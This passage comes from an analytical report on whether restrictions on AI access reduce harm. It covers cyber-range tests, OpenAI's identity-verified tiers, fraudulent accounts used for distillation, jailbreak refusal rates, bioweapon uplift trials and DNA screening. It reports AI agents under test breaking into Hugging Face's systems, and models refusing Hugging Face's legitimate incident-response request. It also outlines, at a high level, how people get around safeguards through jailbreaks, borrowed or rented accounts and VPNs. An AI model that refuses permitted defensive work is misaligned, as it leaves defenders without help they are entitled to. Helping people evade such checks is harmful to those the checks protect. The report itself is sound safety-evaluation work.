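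| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 1,000 | 700 |
| Share that victims detect and report | 20% | 30% |
| Recorded attacks | 200 | 210 |

This is a serious problem for evaluating Glasswing, because its purpose was to give defenders better tools. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. If the bank would otherwise have blamed a careless customer, using the model prevented a loss but increased the number of recorded attacks. Counts of known software flaws also rise when defenders get better at finding them.

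Researchers would do better to follow a fixed set of organisations and measure losses that are hard to hide, such as days when a hospital has to turn patients away. Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to 200, so researchers could compare those that joined in April with those that joined later. But the early partners were not typical. Anthropic chose them because their software was so important, which may also make them more attractive to attackers.

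### What models could do by December

AISI has since tested models on a much harder range. *Zero Energy* simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

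| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A dozen runs are enough because the difference is so large. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true average failure rate were above about 22%, it would have been unlikely to succeed in all 12 runs.

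Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how the test differed from a real attack. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the test measured the model's capabilities but not whether a member of the public could use them.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models from another company could break into a well-defended one, and OpenAI had released the better of them to the public with safeguards. Anthropic may have gained time by withholding Mythos Preview, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched in November. OpenAI now relies on safeguards to keep most users from using its models' hacking abilities, and on identity checks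 to decide who gets more access to them.

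## Checking who the customer is: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

A request to find security flaws in code can come from a programmer or a criminal, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for checking who is asking. Under Trusted Access, which began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, OpenAI verifies customers and relaxes its safeguards for those it approves.

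### From a pilot to tiers of access

At first, verified individuals got fewer refusals from existing models, and a few organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI added further tiers and a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that can examine compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. Since August the programme has had two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers advanced work such as writing exploits and attacking a client's network to test its security.

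Individuals verify their identity through Persona, an outside service. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI considers other signals besides the government ID, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI also weighs the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity. Organisations go through a separate review. OpenAI gives access only after it has finished reviewing the request, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

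Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential and prevents anyone from copying it. A credential saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September but later gave existing users until 1 October.

The rules became stricter with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that month but reserved its strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers. According to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026), the group included the US government and companies already in Trusted Access, but OpenAI declined to name them.

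On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that only selected Red customers could use it at first, and that programs calling the model had to connect from approved networks by default. At the end of November, OpenAI listed these levels of access:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
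|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Needs separate approval |

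Individuals can apply only for Blue, so showing a government ID does not by itself unlock the most dangerous abilities. In OpenAI's test of advanced hacking requests, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95%. For the most dangerous work, OpenAI's choice of organisations therefore matters much more than its ID check on individuals.

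### One usage figure

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. In its announcements of the programme, OpenAI does not say how many people applied, how many it refused or removed, or how much misuse it found among approved users. In the April announcement, it set a goal of expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

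Without the number of applicants, the figure of 2,000 approvals doesn't show whether OpenAI accepts nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Even a refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a refused applicant may be a criminal, a 17-year-old or a professional whose documents failed to scan.

By November OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. OpenAI apologised but did not say how many accounts lost access or whether any belonged to people who should not have passed verification.

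### What a check on identity can do

An identity check can reduce misuse by deterring people who don't want to give their name, excluding people known to have misused a service, and helping investigators trace an attack to a person. Suppose 100 people would misuse Daybreak if it were open to everyone. If 40 of them never apply because they would have to show ID, and OpenAI recognises and refuses another 10, it will record only 10 refusals even though the check kept out 50 people. But some of those 50 may do the same harm with another model, so neither number measures the harm avoided.

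The other 50 get in, some because they have never been caught doing anything wrong and others because they work for an approved organisation and misuse its access. Someone may also rent out an account. A hardware key makes it much harder for a thief with a stolen password to log in, but it can't stop the owner from logging in and handing over the laptop. OpenAI forbids sharing access with outsiders, and its monitoring might detect a sudden change in how someone uses an account.

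Attackers can also try to jailbreak the public model, and if that gets them what they need, they don't have to pass the identity check. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards in addition to these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which real attacks succeed.

Users can also switch suppliers, and legitimate ones have already done so. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Forlini reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help responding, but they refused, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. An identity check could have let Hugging Face keep using the better tool. But anyone can use the Chinese model, including the attackers an identity check is meant to keep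 out.

Background checks on gun buyers have the same weakness. They can stop a buyer with a criminal record, but few of the prisoners in the 2016 survey had bought their gun from a dealer under their own name. A licence requirement may deter people from buying a gun for someone else, but an AI account is easier to lend than a gun because the owner can keep using it.

### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's experience shows how many false accounts a well-funded group can create. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and train their own models on them. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that in June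 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges. Alibaba had no comment.

Anthropic competes with these companies and wanted the government to act against them, so it had a reason to make the threat look large. But in accusing them, it also publicized a failure of its own controls. The accusations cover only the accounts that Anthropic detected.

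The fraudulent accounts most often exploited Anthropic's arrangements for education, security research and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. OpenAI should expect the same problem, since a programme that gives security researchers better access also gives other people a reason to pose as them.

These cases don't show that people can defeat a government ID check on the same scale, because Anthropic does not say what checks the accounts had passed. Requiring ID would also make bulk copying harder, since the copiers would need thousands of convincing identities, but a criminal who wants to break into one company may need only one.

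### Checks by cloud companies

A person who switches to a large open-weight model often has to rent computers to run it, so cloud companies could check people whom AI developers can't. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

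The identity check rested on an executive order from January 2021, and the reporting duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even the full proposal would have required no further check on customers who passed as American, and no check on people who ran smaller models on their own computers.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to digital access checks comes from age checks on pornography sites. Louisiana began requiring these sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws, and 16 of them explicitly required a government ID, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Because the laws took effect at different times and only some large sites obeyed, researchers could compare states with and without a law and see where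 users went.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, measured Google searches in states with the laws and compared them with a synthetic control built from states without one. Three months after the laws passed, they found large differences:

| Searches for | Change |
|---|---|
| The largest site that complied | −51% |
| The largest site that did not comply | +48.1% |
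| VPN services | +23.6% |

A VPN (virtual private network) makes a user appear to be somewhere else, such as in a state without the law. Lang and colleagues published their plan before doing the analysis, then repeated the analysis with many different statistical choices and got similar results. This makes their findings less likely to depend on the choice of model, as many findings in gun research do.

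The percentages can't be added because each has a different starting point. If the complying site had 1,000 searches and the other site had 500, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only about 240. Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits, although Lang and colleagues found that the two were strongly correlated for these sites. If Google records a VPN user's searches in the state where the user appears to be, the measured fall in searches will be too large in the restricted state, and searches may rise in the comparison states.

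Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided some of these problems by measuring the time that individual people spent on pornography sites. Their data followed the same people over time. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top sites before the restrictions, they estimated:

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
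| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| Ended | 10 |

The restrictions applied to only 50 of the 100 hours, and 40 of those 50 continued in some form. In the formula for harm avoided, A is 50 and b is 0.4, because people used VPNs to get around the restriction for 30 hours, which left 20 blocked. Half of the blocked hours moved to other sites, so s is 0.5, and k is 1 if an hour on one site is equivalent to an hour on another. The formula then gives 10, the number of hours that ended. Most of the leakage came from circumvention, which would not have shown up in a study of rival sites alone.

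But these figures mainly reflect the effect of a block, not an identity check. Ford (2025) points out in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* that many platforms, including Pornhub, cut off everyone in the affected states instead of verifying ages. Adults willing to show ID on those sites couldn't do so. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how many people would comply with a check or give up because of one.

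They also combine adults and minors, while the laws are meant to protect minors. The 10% fall in total viewing could include most of the viewing by minors or almost none of it. Similarly, a fall in total use of an AI model would not show how much use had fallen among the few users who intended harm.

The 80% of restricted viewing that continued is a poor forecast for hacking tools. A VPN hides a user's location but can't verify their account, so an attacker would have to borrow, rent or forge an identity. Pornography sites are also closer substitutes for one another than AI models are, at least until competitors match a new model. But someone planning a profitable attack will probably make more effort than someone looking for a video. These differences work in opposite directions, so the pornography studies can't show whether more or fewer attackers would get around a check. They still show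 that when only some suppliers restrict access, use of those suppliers can fall a lot while total use falls much less.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, which let researchers measure what people lose when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Their difference-in-differences analysis covered the eight weeks before the ban, the ban itself and the four weeks after it.

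During the ban, Italian developers' combined output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes fell by 6.4% relative to that of developers in the other two countries. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

An earlier study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which Bonabi and colleagues summarise, compared only the four days before and after the ban began. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of developers' output. Four days may be too short to detect an effect, since a programming task can take weeks. But the two studies also disagree about inexperienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that this group did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised this group's productivity the most.

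The later study has data on many developers, but only one country lost access, so anything else that slowed work in Italy during those weeks, such as a public holiday that France and Portugal did not share, would look like an effect of the ban. Bonabi and colleagues considered whether developers had used VPNs or other AI models, and concluded from further checks that this was unlikely to have changed the results much.

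If the 6.4% figure is right, many legitimate users did not fully replace ChatGPT within a month. Some attackers might not replace a restricted model quickly either, but the study doesn't measure misuse, and users have far more models to choose from now than in 2023. The study is better evidence of the burden a restriction can place on legitimate users. Daybreak places some of this burden on defenders in regions where it is unavailable, and on researchers who are unwilling to submit an ID.

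### Data that would allow a test

OpenAI could start by publishing the number of applications, approvals, refusals and removals in each tier, with the reasons. It could also report confirmed misuse per 1,000 approved accounts. These figures would show how the programme operates, but measuring its effect also requires a comparison group.

Researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the eligibility line, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose OpenAI scored applicants from 0 to 100 and approved those with at least 60. Applicants who scored 59 and 61 would be much alike, except that only those who scored 61 would have access. If they then committed more misuse, access would be the likely reason. OpenAI would have to record the scores and apply the line consistently, because the comparison fails if reviewers push applicants they like from 59 to 60.

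Misuse may be too rare for this test. If 1% of people with access misused it, detecting a drop to 0.5% would take about 4,700 applicants on each side of the line, by the formula used for the Fable 5 suspension. Daybreak may not have that many users in total. The test would work better for common outcomes, such as how many flaws applicants repaired. Even then, it would leave out people whom the check deterred from applying, and it would provide little evidence about applicants far from the line.

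OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that it judges to be higher risk. If it bases that judgement on a score, it could compare accounts just above and just below the threshold. Both groups would be ordinary users, so the sample could be far larger than one drawn from Daybreak applicants.

The hardware-key rule applied to individuals from 1 October, while organisations followed a separate process. OpenAI could therefore compare the change in account theft among individuals with the change among organisations, as long as it didn't tighten both sets of rules at once. If the verification fault affected accounts regardless of how people used them, OpenAI could also fairly compare the owners who lost access with those who kept it.

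OpenAI could measure the strength of the check itself much more cheaply by hiring testers to apply with forged documents or borrowed identities. If it rejected 70 of 100 such applications, the true rejection rate for those methods would probably be between about 60% and 80%. A hundred attempts are enough because each one tests the check, whereas a study of real attacks depends on rare events. The estimate would apply to criminals only to the extent that the testers matched their skill and funding.

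Finally, OpenAI could work with other developers to measure switching. Riley reports that Google and Anthropic also give vetted defenders special access. Without exchanging names, the companies could compare scrambled versions of applicants' identities and count how many people refused by one had gained access through another. The count would leave out anyone who moved to an open-weight model.

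## Biological weapons safeguards: judging a control when the harm has not happened

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, including classifiers that block a narrow range of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards. The company added them as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training develop such a weapon.

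No AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties is on record. There was none before the safeguards either, so a before-and-after comparison can't show whether they work.

### What ten quiet years would show

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T years without an attack, the highest rate compatible with the record at the usual 95% level is therefore about 3 ÷ T, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Ten years without an attack would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years. If we count only from May 2025, the limit is nearly two a year.

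Suppose the true rate is 0.02 attacks a year, or one every 50 years, and a safeguard halves it. The chance of a decade without attacks is 82% without the safeguard and 90% with it, so such a decade is almost no evidence of whether the safeguard works. A study would need 2,350 years without the safeguard and another 2,350 with it to detect the reduction, by the formula used for hacking incidents. Even if the safeguard stopped every attack, it would take 150 years without one to produce a statistically significant result.

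An effect this hard to detect can still be large. If each attack killed 100,000 people, halving the rate from one attack every 50 years to one every 100 would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. That is as many as the hypothetical gun laws in Schell and colleagues' simulation would have saved nationwide.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These cases show that some people may be trying to use AI for this purpose, but they don't show how much harm the blocks prevented. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it was no longer certain of this for its current models.

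### Testing the links instead

Since nobody can measure the outcome, researchers test the steps between a model and an attack one at a time. For a safeguard to prevent much harm, four things have to be true:

| Condition | How researchers can test it |
|---|---|
| The model would help an attacker | Give some people the model and others only the internet |
| The safeguard withholds that help | Pay skilled testers to try to get past it |
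| Attackers can't get equal help elsewhere | Repeat the trials with other models and tools |
| Later controls would not have stopped the attack anyway | Test those controls, for example with trial orders to DNA suppliers |

Such tests can show that a safeguard doesn't work more easily than they can show that it does. If any of the four conditions is clearly false, the safeguard achieves little, and one good study may be enough to show this. If all four hold, the safeguard probably makes an attempt less likely to succeed, but the number of lives it saves also depends on how many people try, which these tests can't measure.

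### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift so far. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

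Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

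Other measures tended to favour the AI group. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. A pooled analysis, which they had not planned in advance, estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range makes a fivefold or tenfold gain from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, at least for novices with 156 hours in the laboratory. An attacker might have more time, but would also have to find a laboratory and materials, both of which the trial supplied.

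Some people took the result as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing rather than reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation for part of it. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they checked participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

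Bad advice from the models therefore seems to have caused some of the failures that people had blamed on inexperience. But the 29 may also have been more able than the others, who might have failed even with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that society should not rely on inexperience for protection, because some misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult, but very few completed the whole core sequence.

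### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot and the larger planning trials that informed the company's stronger safeguards. In the pilot, run in 2024 with eight people, Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. Both groups did surprisingly well, though the tasks were fairly basic. In the planning trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference.

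Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which listed no human uplift trials at six other AI companies as of July 2025. A written plan is also far from a working weapon. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, concludes that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because they left out physical obstacles. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible.

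Anthropic has since published further human tests in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models:

| Model | Participants with the model | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 PhD-level biologists | 6 with the internet only, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6 | Significantly better plans than with the internet only |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 7 PhD chemists | 3 with the internet only | Significant uplift |
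| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 5 three-person teams | None reported | No plan without critical gaps |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Panel of experts | None reported | Biologists' median uplift score was 2 out of 4 |

In the Mythos Preview trial, participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for a difficult but already published procedure. Anthropic had graders check the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The best plan had two, so none would have worked as written. The improvement could still matter to an attacker who can correct mistakes by trial and error. But small differences in the score mean little, since people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups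 had three.

Anthropic's strongest sign that AI can replace rare expertise came from a harmless exercise in which biologists paired with AI experts designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. In June, Anthropic reported that two of the three teams with general microbiologists had beaten all three teams with plant disease specialists. In September, with five teams and a newer model, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though Anthropic says graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. These results are consistent with AI removing most of the specialists' advantage, but five or six teams are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and no team worked without AI for comparison.

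OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether the model can predict the results of experiments, invent computational methods and carry out work in a simulated laboratory. These tests measure what the model can do by itself, not how much more a person could do with its help.

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims only if they have enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days of access rather than weeks. Two evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed test that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that a model is safe.

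Thresholds can also change between tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic had said in April that the old wording, read very literally, already applied to many models. The new wording is more precise, but a model's status under it can't be compared with an earlier model's status under the old wording. RAND avoided this problem by keeping the same rating scale across editions.

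### What a trial on an old model can still tell us

Hong and colleagues published their results eight months after their trial began, and by then newer models were available. Knowledge tests are much faster to run, and their results suggest that models are still improving at biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that on three of four such tests, the model outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested.

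If an old model helped people, a more capable successor probably helps at least as much, so a positive result remains useful as a lower limit. A null result is less useful because the successor may help where the old model didn't. Results from the internet-only group stay informative for longer because they show how often novices succeed without AI and where they fail.

An old trial can also help estimate the effect of substitution. If open-weight models run about a year behind the best closed ones, a trial of closed models from mid-2025 shows roughly how much help people could get from a downloaded model in mid-2026. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed with the internet alone, 8% with an open-weight model and 10% with a restricted one. In a trial comparing the restricted model with the internet alone, the model would double the success rate. But if everyone blocked from it switches to the open-weight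 model, the safeguard prevents two successes per 100 attempts, not five.

A better trial would therefore have three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the best open-weight model as well, and one with the restricted model. If it counted only complete successes, it would need about 430 people per group to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% rate, and about 3,200 to distinguish 8% from 10%. It would need fewer people if it measured progress through intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues found differences this way that did not show up in final success rates.

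### From testers' hours to expected deaths

Uplift trials usually remove a model's safeguards, so they can't show how well the safeguards work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to find out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated limit. In their example, a developer pays skilled testers to seek help with a set of harmful requests from the protected model, and records how long it takes them to succeed. An "uplift model" then turns that time into risk:

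risk = attempts a year × average chance of success × damage per success

added risk = risk with the protected model − risk with no model

The chance of success depends on how long an attacker is willing to work. Safeguards use up part of that time.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty people a year attempt an attack. Ten give up after three months and the other ten after a year. The testers' results suggest that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, so someone who spends 12 months gets only as far as they would have in six months without the safeguards.

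| | Chance of success in 3 months | Chance of success in 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Model without safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 0.4% | 0.04 |

The model adds 0.10 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. If each of these attacks kills 10,000 people, the safeguards reduce the added risk from 1,000 expected deaths a year to 300. The developer would compare the 300 expected deaths with the limit it had set.

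Experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage and how long attackers would persist, and these are the model's weakest inputs. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the added risk would be 3,000 deaths, and with two attempts it would be 30. The safeguards would still remove 70% of the added risk in each case, because the number of attempts and the damage multiply every row equally. A developer can therefore defend the percentage more easily than the number of deaths.

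The percentage can also depend on how long an attacker persists. An attacker willing to work for two years instead of one could get past the safeguards and still have a year for everything else, which gives the same 1% chance as a year with an unprotected model. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and recommend cautious estimates, though they warn that too much caution could burden companies unnecessarily.

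The example covers only novices acting alone with less than $30,000, while the users in Anthropic's September report were scientists. It also assumes that making a model available doesn't change how many people attempt an attack. If AI makes an attack seem easier, more people may try, and its result would be too low.

Safeguards can fail after release, so the developer in the example keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with illustrative settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit after the safeguards failed completely. That would leave enough time for a fix only because the imagined attack takes months to prepare, and a one-month deadline would help little against a cyberattack that takes a day.

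The safeguards also have to be switched on, because a test of the filters cannot show what happens in conversations that never pass through them. The Next Web's headline figure is 133 million contractor conversations without the biological filters, though this does not mean that any contractor sought a weapon.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the safety case as one approach among several. A developer could instead argue that its model can't help enough to matter, or that society can become resilient enough to cope with misuse.

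### Other models and biological tools

The uplift model compares outcomes with and without the developer's model, so it can miss risk when several companies sell similar models. Suppose five companies each offer an unprotected model as capable as the one in the example, and together they raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.11 a year. If any one company withdraws its model, the number stays at 0.11 because attackers can use the other four. Each company could truthfully report that it adds no risk, even though the five together add 0.10 successful attacks a year. An evaluator should therefore also estimate what would happen if every comparable model had the same safeguard. Open-weight models limit what even a rule covering all the companies could achieve.

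Specialised biological tools, such as programs that design proteins, are another possible substitute. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, because the survey was not limited to dangerous tools. The best-performing tools are more worrying. Of these, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools, were fully open source.

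A novice who doesn't know how to use a specialised tool could get help from a general model. SecureBio already tests whether general models can design proteins with such tools. Safeguards on a general model may therefore keep some novices from using the specialised tools. They would do much less to stop a trained biologist, who can use the tools without help.

The safeguards also affect legitimate researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that sent about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore no longer considered most of the earlier interruptions necessary. Scientists who need the restricted abilities can get them through a verification programme, but the trade publication R&D World reports that it is by invitation only and that Anthropic has begun with selected US organisations. Scientists elsewhere,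 like the people the safeguards are meant to stop, may turn to open tools.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This control applies at a later step than a safeguard on a model. A person who switches from Claude to an open-weight model avoids Anthropic's classifiers but may still have to order DNA.

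That advantage disappears if some suppliers don't screen, or screen badly. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to obtain pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers knew how screening worked and set out to defeat it, so the test shows that a skilled buyer could get through at nearly every company, but not how a novice would have fared.

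AI could make screening less effective by helping people design orders that avoid detection. Anthropic uses a SecureBio test of this ability. Mythos 5 produced designs that met the test's requirements for two of ten targets, and Anthropic's threshold for even low concern is all ten. Anthropic is not confident that scores on this test predict success in the real world. The test also measures the model's skill, not how many bad orders suppliers catch.

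In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen orders. Because this was a condition of funding, it did not oblige every company to screen every order. Someone planning an attack could pay privately and buy from a supplier that does not screen, just as a gun buyer can avoid a background check that covers only licensed dealers by buying from a private seller. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework. Anthropic has welcomed the US government's plan to strengthen screening.

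Two controls together can stop more attacks than either alone, but how many more depends on who gets past the first. Suppose safeguards on AI models stop 50 of 100 attempts, and screening would stop 80% of a random sample of attempts. The people behind the other 50 attempts have already got past one control, so they are probably more skilled than average. If screening stops only 60% of their attempts, 20 get through, compared with ten if it stopped 80%.

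Regulators could measure screening directly by sending suppliers unannounced test orders throughout the year and recording how many they refuse. They could introduce a stricter rule for some suppliers before others and compare the change in refusals between the two groups. With a few hundred orders, they could detect a large improvement without waiting for an attack.

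## What the cases share, and an evidence scale for AI access controls

Gun researchers had decades of death records and, in most cases, a place with different rules for comparison, but researchers studying AI restrictions mostly have neither.

| Restriction | How often the harm occurs | Best available comparison | Closest substitute | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's 1996 ban, buyback and licensing rules | Hundreds of gun deaths a year | States that gave up more guns and states that gave up fewer | Handguns, other methods of suicide | Fewer gun suicides; effect on total deaths uncertain |
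| Handgun licences in Connecticut and Missouri | Gun deaths every week | A weighted mix of other states | Street and private sales | Probably fewer gun homicides, by an uncertain amount |
| US ban on assault weapons and large magazines | Assault weapons in about 2% of gun crimes | States with and without their own limits | Altered rifles, old magazines | No clear effect from the gun ban; some evidence for magazine limits |
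| Closure of MrDeepFakes | Thousands of posts a week | Other pornography on the same sites | Rival sites | No sharp fall in posting on three other sites |
| Withholding Mythos Preview, suspending Fable 5 | No reliable count of AI-assisted attacks | None | Rival models, within weeks or months | Defenders repaired flaws; nobody measured attacks |
| OpenAI's checks on cybersecurity customers | No published count of misuse | None yet | Other models, borrowed accounts | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces; effect unknown |
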